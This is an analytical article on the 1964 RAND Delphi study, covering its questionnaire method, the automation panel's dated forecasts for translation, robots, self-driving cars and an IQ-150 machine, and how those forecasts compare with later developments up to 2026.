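# The 1964 RAND Delphi study and the accuracy of its AI forecasts

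## How the 1964 study was run and what its dates mean

In September 1964 the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, published forecasts reaching fifty years and more into the future. Eighty-two experts had answered questionnaires about when, if ever, dozens of developments would occur, from reliable weather forecasts to a permanent base on Mars. Olaf Helmer, a mathematician at RAND, ran the study with Theodore Gordon, an outside consultant. They divided the experts into six panels. The automation panel estimated dates for machine translation, household robots and a machine that could score above 150 on an IQ test. The study was therefore an early attempt to get a timetable for artificial intelligence from a group of experts by a stated procedure.

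Gordon and Helmer (1964) pointed out in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* that governments already planned schools, cities and weapons ten to fifty years ahead, and that such plans rest on somebody's intuition about the future. They argued that if planners are going to use intuition anyway, someone should at least collect it systematically from people who know the subject. They also wanted the study to test a method, since they had found almost no tested techniques for looking that far ahead. They used "forecasting" to mean mapping possible futures rather than predicting a single one. They did not claim that the dates were reliable, and they did not expect a study of this kind to catch unforeseen breakthroughs.

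### Why RAND replaced discussion with questionnaires

McKiernan (2007) recounts in *Delphi technique* that RAND dates from 1946, when American military planners wanted a closer link between operations and new technology. Its researchers soon ran into problems they couldn't solve by calculation, because no scientific laws covered them. In the early 1950s, "Project Delphi" studied how to get the most reliable judgment from a group of experts.

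The 1964 study used the Delphi method, which collects experts' opinions without a face-to-face discussion. Gordon and Helmer listed problems that such discussions tend to have: a good talker can win support for a bad argument, people dislike retreating from an opinion they have voiced in public, and members drift toward whatever the majority seems to think. In a Delphi study, each expert fills in a questionnaire alone, the organizers summarize the answers without names, and everyone then sees the summary and answers again. Khodyakov (2023) gives four defining features of the method as researchers use it now (anonymity, repeated rounds, feedback, and a statistical summary of the group's answers), and the 1964 study had all of them. The method was still new then. The first peer-reviewed journal article on it had appeared only in 1963, according to *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi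 method*, a 2023 study of how the method spread.

Anonymity reduces social pressure but does not remove it. Respondents who learn that most colleagues expect something by 1990 have a reason to move their own estimate toward 1990, even if no one has offered an argument for that date. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged this pressure but called it milder than the face-to-face kind.

### The respondents

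The two men approached about 150 people, and 82 returned at least one questionnaire. The respondents were a poor cross-section of the world's experts, since 35 worked at RAND, another 7 were RAND consultants, and only 40 came from outside, 6 of them from Europe. Most were engineers (20), physical scientists (17), or mathematicians and logicians (14). The rest were 12 economists, 9 social scientists and a handful of others, including 5 writers.

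Thirty-one of the outsiders allowed Gordon and Helmer to print their names. They included the science-fiction authors Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, the physicist Dennis Gabor, the philosopher Carl Hempel and the mathematician Richard Hamming, who worked on computing at Bell Laboratories. The list does not match names to panels, so it does not show whether Hamming dated the automation items.

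The six panels covered scientific breakthroughs (Panel 1), population (2), automation (3), space (4), the prevention of war (5) and weapon systems (6). Each went through four questionnaires about two months apart, the first in mid-1963 and the last in early 1964. Every respondent received all six panels' questionnaires, with their own panel's on colored paper. Some also answered other panels' questionnaires, and the organizers counted them as members of those panels from then on.

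### One item through the rounds

The first questionnaire for Panel 1 contained no dates. The organizers asked for inventions and breakthroughs that were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, then condensed the replies into 49 items, including "chemical control over heredity."

In the second round each respondent spread 100 percentage points over a row of time periods, according to how likely the item was to arrive in each. From that spread the organizers worked out, approximately, the year by which the respondent gave the item an even chance of having happened. This is the respondent's 50% year. They then put everyone's 50% years in order. The middle one is the median date, and the span that holds the middle half of them is the quartile range. The median has a practical advantage over an average here, because some people answered "never." An average cannot absorb that answer,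 whereas a median only needs to know that it comes last. (For the control of gravity, the later end of the quartile range was in fact "never.")

The median date for the heredity item was 1993, with a quartile range of 1982 to 2033. A quarter of the respondents chose a year before 1982 as the date by which it had an even chance of happening, and another quarter chose a year after 2033. The organizers recorded that respondents agreed it would happen but disagreed about when.

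For the third round, the researchers reworded the item to concern hereditary defects and "molecular engineering," and asked directly for the year by which it had a 50% chance of happening. Panelists whose answers fell well outside the main group had to explain briefly why. In the fourth round, the panel saw the majority view, that it would happen by 2000, alongside the argument for a later date or never. According to that argument, doctors would have to intervene in the embryo, which they could not reach in the womb, so gestation outside the womb would have to come first. The researchers also reworded the item again, to ask about feasibility, "not necessarily acceptance," and about only some hereditary defects.

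| Round | Questionnaires returned by Panel 1 | Median date | Quartile range | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 1993 | 1982–2033 | 51 years |
| 3 | 18 | 2000 | 1989–2015 | 26 years |
| 4 | 23 | 2000 | 1990–2010 | 20 years |

The range shrank to well under half its first width, but growing agreement may not be the only reason. Between the second and fourth rounds, the question became narrower and the number of people answering doubled. Gordon and Helmer could only conjecture that the sharper wording had helped to narrow the range, and they were even less sure what had moved the median. Other medians moved much further. For the wide use of personality-changing drugs, the median went from 2050 to 2000 to 1983 in the same three rounds.

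After the second round, the organizers judged that there was already a reasonable consensus on 10 of the 49 items, and for these they only announced the consensus and invited objections. They chose, at their own discretion, 17 of the other 39 to pursue further.

### Reading a median date

Gordon and Helmer looked for regularities across the panels, and three of them tell a reader what a date in this study is worth.

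Convergence is the narrowing of the quartile range from one round to a later one. For items that the science, automation, space and weapons panels dated more than once, the final range was typically about 5/8 as wide as the original, so a 24-year range would shrink to 15 years. The automation panel converged least, with a ratio of 0.73 compared with 0.60 to 0.63 for the other three. At that ratio, a 24-year range would shrink only to about 17.5 years.

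Respondents also disagreed more about events that were further off. Among items with a median date no later than 2020, the quartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers, was on average about as wide as the time from 1964 to the median date. About a third of the range fell before the median and two thirds after it, so respondents who expected an event later than the median tended to expect it much later. If the median date was x years away, the range ran on average from about 2x/3 to 5x/3 years after 1964. For example, a median date of 2000 was 36 years away, so the middle half of the answers lay on average between about 1988 and 2024.

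The quartile range measures only how much the respondents differed from one another, not how unsure each of them was. To show that uncertainty, the science, automation and space panels also gave a 90% year, by which they were 90% confident that the item would have happened. For items with median dates up to 2000, the 90% year was typically 1.8 times as far from 1964 as the 50% year, within a band of about 1.6 to 2.0. For the item with a median date of 2000, that puts the 90% year 65 years after 1964, in 2029, with a band from about 2022 to 2036.

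A median date of 2000 meant that half the panel gave the item at least an even chance of arriving by then. The panel would not have been confident until nearly three decades later. An item that arrived in 2020 would be twenty years past its median date but still within the typical quartile range and ahead of the typical 90% year. Even a panel with perfect judgment would see about half its items arrive after their median dates, so a late arrival alone does not make a forecast wrong.

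The dates also depend on unstated assumptions about effort. Gordon and Helmer asked the weapons panel for two dates, one if things went on as they were and another if a government mounted a crash program. For more than half of the weapon systems, the respondents expected a crash program to cut the wait at least in half. The other panels were not asked for both dates, so each member of the automation panel had to guess how much money and talent would go into, say, machine translation. Two people with the same view of the technology could easily give different years.

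### Turnover, wording and competence

Delphi depends on the same people seeing the group's answers and reconsidering their own, which mostly did not happen in this study. The automation panel returned 10, 10, 15 and 19 questionnaires in the four rounds. Of its participants, 15% answered all four questionnaires and 42% answered one. These percentages and the total of 54 returns fit a panel of 26 people, of whom 4 answered every time and 11 answered once. At least 9 of the 19 people who set the final dates had not answered the first questionnaire. About 8% of the science panel answered all four. The weapons panel was the steadiest, at 40%.

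Numbers this small also make the statistics fragile. When ten people answer, each end of the quartile range depends on roughly the third answer from that end, and one new respondent with firm views can shift it by years. Any given item may have had even fewer answers, since the organizers counted partly completed questionnaires as returns.

Gordon and Helmer separated repeat respondents from the rest on one question, the chance of a major war. The war panel's estimates fell between June 1963 and January 1964. Among members who answered both times, none raised their estimate for the next ten years, and the typical cut was a fifth of the original value, so the fall reflected a real change of opinion. The convergence figures for the other panels mix repeat respondents with newcomers, so some of the narrowing may have come from changes in who answered.

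Gordon and Helmer listed panel turnover first among the faults of their study. They thought a contract with the participants might have kept the panels together, and that one month between rounds would have been better than two. They also admitted that many of the questions, "perhaps even a majority," were ambiguous. In several cases they had asked for the date of something that was bound to happen gradually. One respondent complained that people who agreed on every point of technology could still give answers at opposite ends of a range because they had read the question differently. Gordon and Helmer reworded some items during the study, including the one on machine intelligence.

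The respondents' competence was also uneven. Each panel's questions covered a field too wide for anyone to know in full, and the volunteers from other panels diluted the expertise further. Gordon and Helmer suggested that future respondents rate their own competence on each question. They also accepted part of the complaint that a median sets aside outlying answers, which may be right. The method addresses this by letting dissenters state their reasons and having the others weigh them, but Gordon and Helmer conceded that they had not pressed hard enough for those reasons or given the panel a proper chance to criticize them. They thought an extra round would have been worth the trouble.

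One panelist objected that a published forecast can change the thing it forecasts. The organizers doubted that theirs would have any such effect, but they also showed that a forecast can account for its own effect and still be correct. Suppose that announcing a probability x for some event makes its real probability f(x). The forecaster needs an x for which f(x) = x. If f is continuous, such an x exists, because a curve that stays between 0 and 1 has to meet the diagonal somewhere. For example, suppose that announcing a 0% chance of war would make people careless and leave the real chance at 80%, while announcing 100% would frighten them enough to reduce it to 20%, with a straight line between. Then a forecast of 50% produces a chance of 50%. To find such a forecast in practice, the forecaster needs a good guess about how people will react.

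### Whether feedback improves accuracy

Part of the 5/8 figure probably came from the study's design rather than from the experts learning from each other. Gordon and Helmer mostly dropped items that reached an early consensus, and asked again about items whose first range of answers was wide. When a small group gives an unusually wide spread of answers, a second try will tend to give a narrower one by chance alone. Respondents at the edges also had to explain their answers, while those near the middle did not, and the easiest way to avoid explaining was to move toward the middle. Three years later, in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, Helmer-Hirschberg (1967; the same Helmer, under the name in RAND's catalogue) called the quartile range crucial, because the organizers invite respondents who fall outside it to defend their answers or reconsider them. Answers can therefore converge without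 anybody changing their mind. Gordon and Helmer knew that they could not tell persuasion from pressure, and listed the question for further research.

Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that opinions in a series of RAND experiments usually converged markedly, with the spread narrowing each round. In the spring and summer of 1968, RAND ran a larger set of experiments to test whether opinions converged on the truth. These used almanac-type factual questions whose answers the experimenters knew. More often than not, anonymous feedback made the group's estimates more accurate, while face-to-face discussion made them less accurate.

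This is decent evidence for using questionnaires instead of a meeting, but much weaker evidence for the dates forecast in 1964. Someone in the group usually has some idea of the answer to an almanac question, and feedback lets people who are guessing move toward the answers of those who aren't. Nobody on the automation panel had that kind of partial knowledge about when a machine would pass an IQ test.

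The harshest criticism came from inside RAND. In *Delphi Assessment*, a report for the US Air Force, Sackman (1974) judged Delphi by the ordinary standards of social science (sampling, test design, the choice of experts, the interpretation of results) and concluded that it was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated "in principle and probably in practice." Sackman would have kept it only as an informal aid to thinking and wanted properly designed questionnaires and experiments in its place. Much of the criticism closely fits the 1964 study, whose organizers picked respondents largely from their own institute, lost most of them along the way and changed the questions between rounds. Gordon and Helmer had acknowledged most of these faults themselves but drew a different conclusion from Sackman's. They thought the faults could be repaired and that traditional ways of using expert judgment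 suffered from them at least as badly.

*The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, published in 1977 by the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, offers a different defense. It grants that forecasts are often inaccurate but proposes judging them by whether they help planners tell genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty. By that standard, a wide quartile range is not a failure, because it warns planners that the question is open. The argument has some force, but it does not justify the 1964 ranges as they stand. They mix disagreement about technology with different readings of vague questions, and a reader cannot tell which of the two made a range wide.

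## What the panels forecast for automation and machine intelligence

Like the science panel, the automation panel suggested most of the topics it considered. Gordon and Helmer turned the first replies into a list of nearly forty possible developments and asked the panel to estimate when each would occur. The published forecast contained 25 items. The ideas dropped included pocket-sized personal computers, a permanent telephone number for every individual, and computer systems that would make most legal decisions. Gordon and Helmer did not explain each omission, but in general they stopped pursuing a question if it seemed relatively unimportant and the first answers were far apart.

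Gordon and Helmer plotted the final dates as bars, in order of median date, and printed exact years for only some of them. For the others, the order gives a range. Automated interpretation of medical symptoms, for example, falls between items dated 1979 and 1990, so its median is within that range.

| Automation panel's item | Median date (quartile range, where printed) |
|---|---|
| Tenfold increase in investment in computers for automated process control | 1974 or earlier |
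| Air traffic control that tracks all aircraft and predicts their paths | 1974 (1970–1977) |
| Direct link from stores to banks, to check credit and record transactions | 1974 or 1975 |
| Widespread use of simple teaching machines | 1974 or 1975 |
| Automation of office work and services, displacing 25% of the current workforce | 1975 |
| Education becoming a respectable leisure pastime | 1975 to 1979 |
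| Widespread use of sophisticated teaching machines | 1975 to 1979 |
| Automatic libraries that look up and reproduce copy | 1975 to 1979 |
| Automated looking up of legal information | 1975 to 1979 |
| Automatic language translator with correct grammar | 1975 to 1979 |
| Automated rapid transit | 1975 to 1979 |
| Widespread automatic decision-making at management level, for industrial and national planning | 1979 (1977–1997) |
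| Electronic prosthesis, such as radar for the blind | 1979 to 1990 |
| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | 1979 to 1990 |
| Production-line construction of computers with "motivation by education" | 1979 to 1990 |
| Widespread use of robots for refuse collection, housework, sewer inspection and the like | 1979 to 1990 |
| Widespread use of computers in tax collection, with access to all business records | 1979 to 1990 |
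| Machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1990 (1984–2000) |
| Universal language evolving from automated communication | 1990 to 2000 |
| Automated voting, in the sense of legislating by plebiscite | 1990 to 2010 |
| Automated highways and self-steering cars | 1990 to 2010 |
| Newspapers and magazines transmitted to the home and printed there | 1990 to 2010 |
| Man-machine symbiosis, linking brain and computer directly | 2010 (1985–2600) |
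| International agreements guaranteeing the world's population certain economic minima | 2024 (2018–2100) |
| Centralized, possibly random, wiretapping | 2024 or later, if ever |

About half of the medians fall within twenty years of the study, and more fall between 1975 and 1984 than in any other decade. The order is sometimes surprising. The panel expected robots that collect refuse and do housework, and mass-produced computers with "motivation by education", before a machine that could score above 150 on an IQ test. It expected newspapers printed in the home even later. An earlier version of the item on motivation allowed for individual differences between the computers, so whoever proposed it seems to have imagined machines that would be taught their aims.

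Only three of the 25 items contain a number that could help settle whether they had happened: the tenfold increase in investment, the 25% of the workforce and the score of 150. Five others refer to "widespread" use but give no threshold. Even the 25% figure is ambiguous, because "current work force" could mean office workers or all workers.

Many of the dates also concern adoption more than invention. The fourth questionnaire showed the panel minority arguments that computerized tax collection and automated diagnosis would each take more than twenty years. The objection to tax collection was that it would run into legal difficulties and political conservatism, which are unrelated to what a computer can do. The objection to automated diagnosis was more technical. It held that some symptoms are hard to measure and that bacteria and viruses adapt, so doctors would have to keep revising the method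 the machine used. Someone who thought both machines would be easy to build could still have given late dates for them.

The science panel forecast dates for three closely related developments. Its median for automated language translators was 1972, several years earlier than the automation panel's, though the automation panel's forecast also required correct grammar. It expected a central data store, with wide access for general or specialized information retrieval, by 1980. Its median for man-machine symbiosis was 2020, with a quartile range from 1990 to "never."

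Both panels used "symbiosis" to mean a direct electromechanical connection between a person's brain and a computer that would extend the person's intelligence. Neither panel reached agreement on a date, and Gordon and Helmer cited the item as an example of disagreement that persisted through repeated questioning. The two panels' medians were ten years apart, but that difference means very little because the estimates within each panel ranged so widely.

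### How the machine-intelligence item changed

The IQ machine is the closest the study came to forecasting general machine intelligence, and it started as a different question. The second round asked both the science panel and the automation panel to date "computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth." According to the third questionnaire, the science panel's consensus was that this would not happen soon, if ever. The item then disappeared from that panel's list, and the panel never gave a final date for machine intelligence of any kind.

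The automation panel's answers to the same wording had a late median and an upper quartile of "never," so roughly a quarter or more of the respondents did not expect it to ever happen. For the third round, the organizers rewrote the item to describe a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150, as fewer than one person in a thousand does. In the fourth round, they added that "comprehends" was meant behaviorally, so the machine only had to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams.

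| Round | What the panel had to date | Median date | Quartile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Computers as the most significant intelligence on earth | later than 1995 | upper end "never" |
| 3 | A machine that comprehends IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1995 | 1985–2025 |
| 4 | The same, with comprehension judged by the machine's answers | 1990 | 1984–2000 |

Gordon and Helmer used these figures to illustrate what careful rewording can do and wrote that they "speak for themselves," but the example shows less than the two suggested. They were cautious about drawing a wider lesson because they could not point to a general pattern of success from clearer wording.

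A computer that had become the most significant intelligence on earth could presumably pass an IQ test, but a machine might score 150 on printed puzzles and still be unable to run a business, do original science or cope with an unfamiliar room. A respondent with consistent views should therefore date the IQ machine no later than the original item, and probably much earlier. The rewording would have moved the median date earlier between the second and third rounds even if nobody had changed their mind about the technology. The first wording also asked respondents to judge significance, and some may have answered "never" because they would not call any machine the most significant intelligence, however capable it was.

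The step from the third round to the fourth is better evidence of convergence. The test and the score stayed the same, and the range shrank from 40 years to 16, a much sharper narrowing than was typical of the automation panel. The panel had an argument to consider as well. A minority expected the machine within twenty years, because such problems as generalized pattern recognition would have been solved by then. (Pattern recognition here means, roughly, getting a machine to pick out a shape or regularity in varied material, which diagram puzzles require.)

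It is hard to tell from the published figures how much that argument persuaded anyone, because the definition and some of the panel's members also changed. The early end of the range moved by only a year, from 1985 to 1984, while the late end moved from 2025 to 2000. Some of this movement may be real agreement. But the new definition would also have made the late end earlier, because respondents who had doubted that a machine could "comprehend" anything could now ignore that doubt and estimate only when a machine would produce the answers.

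The panel forecast that a machine would get a high score on a written test by 1990. The panel gave no date for a machine that could do whatever a person can do, and its answer to the one item that came close to that question was much more skeptical.

### Unemployment and the proposed remedies

The panel's median forecast implied that automation would displace a quarter of the office workforce by 1975, which would have given governments about eleven years to prepare. In the second questionnaire, the researchers asked whether the drive toward automation was likely to cause revolutionary social upheavals, and what could reduce the resulting unemployment. Almost all respondents called the problem very serious. One third of them, somewhere between three and six people, expected social upheavals. The majority thought that suitable measures, taken in advance or at least after the fact, would prevent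 severe disruption.

Panel members proposed ten measures, then rated how effective each would be against unemployment, how desirable it was overall and how likely it was to be carried out. The average ratings were as follows.

| Measure | Effectiveness | Desirability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating new types of employment | moderate to high | high | moderate to high |
| Retraining people whom automation had put out of work | moderate | moderate to high | high |
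| All-out vocational training program | minor to moderate | moderate to high | moderate to high |
| Education for better enjoyment of leisure | minor to moderate | moderate to high | moderate to high |
| Massive aid to underdeveloped regions, including parts of the United States | moderate | moderate | moderate |
| Two years of compulsory education after high school | moderate | moderate | moderate |
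| Cutting the working week by 20% by law | minor to moderate | neutral to moderate | moderate to high |
| Massive public works programs, like those of the 1930s | minor to moderate | neutral | moderate |
| Lowering the retirement age by five years by law | minor to moderate | neutral | moderate |
| Protecting household and service jobs from automation by law | none to minor | negative | minor |

The panel preferred education and new kinds of work to sharing out the existing work. It rated no measure highly effective without qualification, and its favorite, new types of employment, is more a hope than a policy, since it leaves open what the new jobs would be and who would create them. The three sets of ratings were also highly correlated. Good measures may be more likely to become law, but people also tend to expect what they want. A 20% cut in working hours was a slight exception, since the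 panel thought it fairly likely but expected it to have only a minor to moderate effect.

At least one respondent held that technology and employment are unrelated, and that technological change was no faster in the 1960s than over the previous hundred years. The organizers printed this comment in the appendix but did not answer it or say which panel the respondent belonged to. The objection matters because all ten measures were based on the assumption that displaced workers would not ordinarily find other jobs.

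Gordon and Helmer were more pessimistic than most of the panel. They warned that a highly automated economy might need only the most able people to manage it, while robots took over many services and large groups found no suitable work despite potential abundance. Earning a living might become a privilege instead of a necessity. They thought "profoundly revolutionary" measures might be needed to keep a democratic society going, and they suggested that services might need protection from automation, a remedy the panel had ranked last on all three counts. Gordon and Helmer also reported an "almost complete acceptance" of the need for regulatory legislation, which is hard to reconcile with the panel's lukewarm ratings for laws on hours and retirement.

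### The world in 1984 and 2000

The organizers combined the main forecasts of all six panels into short descriptions of the world at three dates. By 1984 sophisticated teaching machines would be in general use. Automated libraries would find and copy material for researchers, and translating machines would help people communicate across the world. Automation would extend from many service operations to "some types of decision making at the management level." Armies would have highly automated battlefield equipment.

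The description of 2000 added menial robot services, "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" and a universal language that had grown out of automated communication. For 2100 the organizers no longer claimed consensus and described only what thoughtful people found conceivable. This included household robots, newspapers reproduced in the home, fully automated highways and the direct link between brain and computer. It is odd that household robots appear this late, since the automation panel had given a median date of 1990 or earlier for a robot item that included housework.

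These descriptions are rather misleading because they use "will" for developments that the panel had given little better than an even chance. A quarter of the automation panel put the even-chance date for automatic management decisions at 1997 or later, yet the description of 1984 includes such decisions, if only in part. For the IQ machine, the study's usual ratio between 50% and 90% years would put 90% confidence at about 2011, eleven years after the date at which the summary treats the machine as a fact. The universal language is a stranger case because, according to the fourth questionnaire, most of the panel thought such a language feasible but did not expect it ever to develop, since automation would make one less necessary.

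Gordon and Helmer also listed the ideas that had surprised them. Two concerned the relation between people and machines: actual symbiosis, and the use of computers as "colleagues" rather than servants or slaves. The second had come up in the science panel as one of eight possible changes in the way scientists work, but it was not among the four that the panel strongly agreed were desirable and likely.

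*Prospects of Technological Progress* (Helmer, 1967), a paper for a Tokyo conference by one of the study's organizers, sorted developments by how likely they were to be part of the world of 2000. Helmer considered automated translation, sophisticated teaching machines and central data banks "virtually certain," and highly intelligent machines that collaborated effectively with scientists and engineers very probable. He thought automated highways and a direct link between brain and computer were less probable but still had a good chance.

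Helmer noted that computer components had become 100,000 times faster in twenty years, and he expected the world's total computing power to keep doubling every year for another decade. He thought simpler programming and new display devices would then let researchers work directly with the machine. This is a good argument for faster and more convenient computers but a weaker one for intelligent collaborators, because a faster machine still needs a method for reasoning about a scientific problem, and the paper does not propose one. Helmer also called the expected partnership between a researcher and a computer display the beginning of "true symbiosis," though it was far more modest than the connection between brain and computer whose arrival the two panels had tried to date.

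## How the automation and AI forecasts turned out

RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) judged that many of the 1964 predictions had come true. For the automation forecasts, that judgment depends heavily on what counts as coming true. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, but people still drive nearly all the world's cars, so a forecast of automobile autopilots could be counted as right if limited use is enough and wrong if widespread use is required.

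The panel did not state how to decide whether and when a forecast had come true, so anyone scoring the forecasts has to choose a test. Two are reasonable. Under the first-system test, a forecast comes true when a system does the described job for real users, even if it is expensive, narrow or confined to one place. Under the widespread-use test, it comes true when the people concerned (shoppers, lawyers, households) routinely use such systems in at least one large industrial country. The wording of a forecast sometimes favors one test. For example, the robot forecast refers to "widespread use", while the IQ forecast refers only to "availability".

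The delay ratio is the actual wait from 1964 divided by the wait implied by the median date, so 1 means on time and 2 means the wait was twice as long as forecast. For anything that had not arrived by 2026, the ratio is a minimum based on a wait of 62 years. Medians marked "about" are read off the study's chart.

| Item | Median date | First working system (delay ratio) | Widespread use (delay ratio) |
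|---|---|---|---|
| Language translator (science panel) | 1972 | in service by 1964 | about 2015 (6.4) |
| Language translator with correct grammar | about 1978 | 1977 (0.9) | about 2015 (3.6) |
| Automated looking up of legal information | about 1978 | 1973 (0.6) | 1980s (1.1 to 1.8) |
| Direct link from stores to banks | 1974 or 1975 | 1974 (0.9 to 1) | 1990s (2.4 to 3.5) |
| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | 1979 to 1990 | 1971 (0.3 to 0.5) | 2020s, arguably (more than 2) |
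| Household and other service robots | about 1988 | 2001 (1.5) | not yet (at least 2.6) |
| Automated highways and self-steering cars | about 2002 | 2020, cars only (1.5) | not yet (at least 1.6) |
| Newspapers transmitted to the home | about 2005 | 1938 | about 2008, on screens (1.1) |
| Direct link between brain and computer | 2010 | not yet (at least 1.3) | not yet (at least 1.3) |
| Displacement of 25% of the workforce by office automation | 1975 | does not apply | not yet (at least 5.6) |
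| Guaranteed economic minima | 2024 | not yet (at least 1) | not yet (at least 1) |
| Machine scoring above 150 on an IQ test | 1990 | 2026, on a Mensa test (2.4) | does not apply |

### Records, text and translation

The panel's best forecasts were about looking up and recording information. Mead Data Central launched Lexis, a commercial service for searching the full text of laws and court decisions, in April 1973, about five years before the panel's median forecast. In January 1974 a savings bank in Lincoln, Nebraska, put terminals in local supermarkets so that customers could use their accounts there. The panel had expected such links at almost exactly that time, though most shoppers did without them until debit cards spread in the 1990s.

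These forecasts were easier to make than they look. John Horty, a lawyer at the University of Pittsburgh, had demonstrated computer searches of statutes to the American Bar Association in 1960. A panelist in 1964 therefore only had to guess how soon someone would pay for such a system, not whether one could be built.

A literal reading of the newspaper item can mislead, because the panel was right about electronic delivery and roughly right about its timing, but wrong about printing at home. The *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* began sending a facsimile edition by radio to receivers in homes in December 1938, so the technology was 25 years old when the panel forecast a date for it. Home printing never caught on, but *The New York Times* opened its website in 1996, and by late 2008 more Americans named the internet than newspapers as a main source of national and international news, according to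 the Pew Research Center.

Automated medical diagnosis came into general use decades after the first working system. In 1971 Tim de Dombal and colleagues in Leeds, England, ran a program on 304 patients with acute abdominal pain. Its diagnosis was correct in 91.8% of cases, against 79.6% for the most senior doctor who saw each patient. The program dealt with only one complaint and needed staff to record the symptoms on a structured form, and few hospitals adopted it. Routine use arguably came only in the 2020s, when large numbers of people started describing their symptoms to chatbots, though a doctor still usually makes the diagnosis. The minority who told the panel that general use would take more than twenty years, partly because some symptoms are hard to measure, were closer than the median forecast.

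Machine translation is the clearest miss, at least if the forecast meant widespread use. The science panel's median forecast was 1972, a wait of 8 years. If 2015 is a fair date for routine use, the actual wait was 51 years, about 6.4 times as long. The study's 90% confidence dates were usually 1.8 times as far from 1964 as its medians, which would put the one for translation in about 1978, some 37 years before 2015.

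That result depends on the arrival date chosen and on whose forecast is scored. Google opened its free translation service in 2006, and using that date would cut the ratio to 5.25. By 2016 the service had more than 500 million users. The automation panel asked for correct grammar and gave a median of about 1978. Scoring its forecast against the same 2015 arrival gives a ratio of 51/14, or 3.6, and a 90% year of about 1989.

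If the machine translation forecast referred to the first working system, it was not a miss. The US Air Force was already using a machine to translate Russian texts in 1964, although human editors had to repair the output. In 1977 the Canadian government began using METEO, a program that translated weather bulletins from English into French and needed little correction. METEO worked because weather bulletins have a small vocabulary and a few sentence patterns. Ordinary language was harder, and a US government advisory committee reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. Funding fell sharply after that report. Neither panel could have known about the report, but both should have allowed for the possibility of such a setback in their estimates.

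### Robots, cars and brain implants

Machines that act in the physical world arrived later than the panel expected on either reading. Electrolux started selling a robot vacuum cleaner in 2001, and iRobot's much cheaper Roomba followed in 2002. In 2014, Scientific American reviewed forecasts that Isaac Asimov, one of the RAND respondents, had published separately in 1964. It credited him with foreseeing "single-duty household robots" and self-driving cars. By the same generous standard, the panel would also be right about household robots, though they arrived about 13 years later than it expected.

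But the item described robots as "household slaves", and a machine that only vacuums is a weak match. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid home robot that human operators could guide remotely through tasks it had not learned. In late 2026, robots that can cook, tidy and clean are still not common household possessions. The panel's forecast implied a 90% chance that they would be by about 2007.

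Automated highways were demonstrated before the median forecast date of about 2002. In 1991 the US Congress asked for a prototype by 1997, and in August 1997 cars and buses steered themselves along several miles of freeway near San Diego. The Department of Transportation then withdrew its support, and no country built a network. Self-driving cars later came into public use with the equipment in the vehicle instead of the road. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020, and by 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week.

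The panel did fairly well on self-driving cars, a standard example of an overoptimistic forecast. Its median of 2002 was 38 years away, and 1.8 times that is 68 years, which puts the 90% year at about 2032. (The multiplier comes from items with medians up to 2000, so this applies it slightly outside its range.) Even if self-driving cars become common only around 2030, the panel will not have been badly overconfident.

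No implant has yet linked a brain to a computer in a way that extends a person's intelligence, as both panels' forecasts required. The devices built so far restore abilities that the patient has lost. In 2004 surgeons gave Matthew Nagle, a man paralyzed from the neck down, an implant that let him move a computer cursor by thinking about it, and Neuralink put its first implant into a patient in January 2024. The missed median is weak evidence about the panel's judgment, because its members never came close to agreeing on a date.

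### Office work

The panel expected office automation to displace a quarter of the workforce by 1975. Instead, clerical employment in the United States grew from 10–11 million in 1964 to about 15 million in 1975. This was the least accurate of the near-term forecasts, and the outcome was in the direction that the lone dissenter on technology and employment would have predicted.

Computers did take over a great deal of filing, sorting and calculating, while the growth of banking, insurance and government created other office jobs. The forecast was still wrong, even if displacement is distinguished from a fall in employment, because the panel treated displacement as a cause of mass unemployment and rated ten remedies for it.

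Office jobs did decline. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly 23 million office and administrative support jobs in 2000 and about 18.5 million in 2023, a fall of about a fifth. The comparison is rough because the bureau changed how it classifies occupations, and automation was only one cause of the decline. Recent evidence suggests that AI's effect on employment is concentrated among young workers. In a paper whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Neither finding amounts to the loss of a quarter of the workforce.

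### Items that depended on political choice

Some late items are almost no help in judging how well the panel understood technology. The panel expected legislation by automated plebiscite between 1990 and 2010. In January 2003 the Swiss municipality of Anières let residents vote over the internet in a binding local referendum, so the technology existed within that period. Legislatures elsewhere did not want to give up their powers, and many security experts advise against internet voting, so a delay ratio for this item would measure political willingness to adopt the system.

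The forecast of agreements guaranteeing economic minima had a similar result. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, in force since 1976, recognizes a right to an adequate standard of living, but it only obliges states to work toward it as their resources allow. The International Labour Organization estimated that 52.4% of the world's people had at least one form of social protection in 2023. The forecast therefore missed its median date of 2024, though its quartile range extends to 2100. It also specified that high production due to automation would lead to the guarantees. Production has grown greatly since 1964, so it is mainly the agreements that are lacking.

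Political choice also made one development arrive earlier than forecast. The panel put centralized wiretapping last on its list, in 2024 or later if ever. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. This only partly matches the forecast, because the records showed who called whom and when, but not what they said. The collection still began at least eleven years before the panel's median date, and the panel may have been guessing what a democracy would tolerate.

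### The IQ machine

The panel's median forecast for a machine scoring above 150 on an IQ test was 1990. By 1964, when the report came out, Thomas Evans at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already written a program that solved geometric-analogy questions from intelligence tests. A person had to type in descriptions of the drawings. The program answered only this type of question, so it could not be given an overall IQ score.

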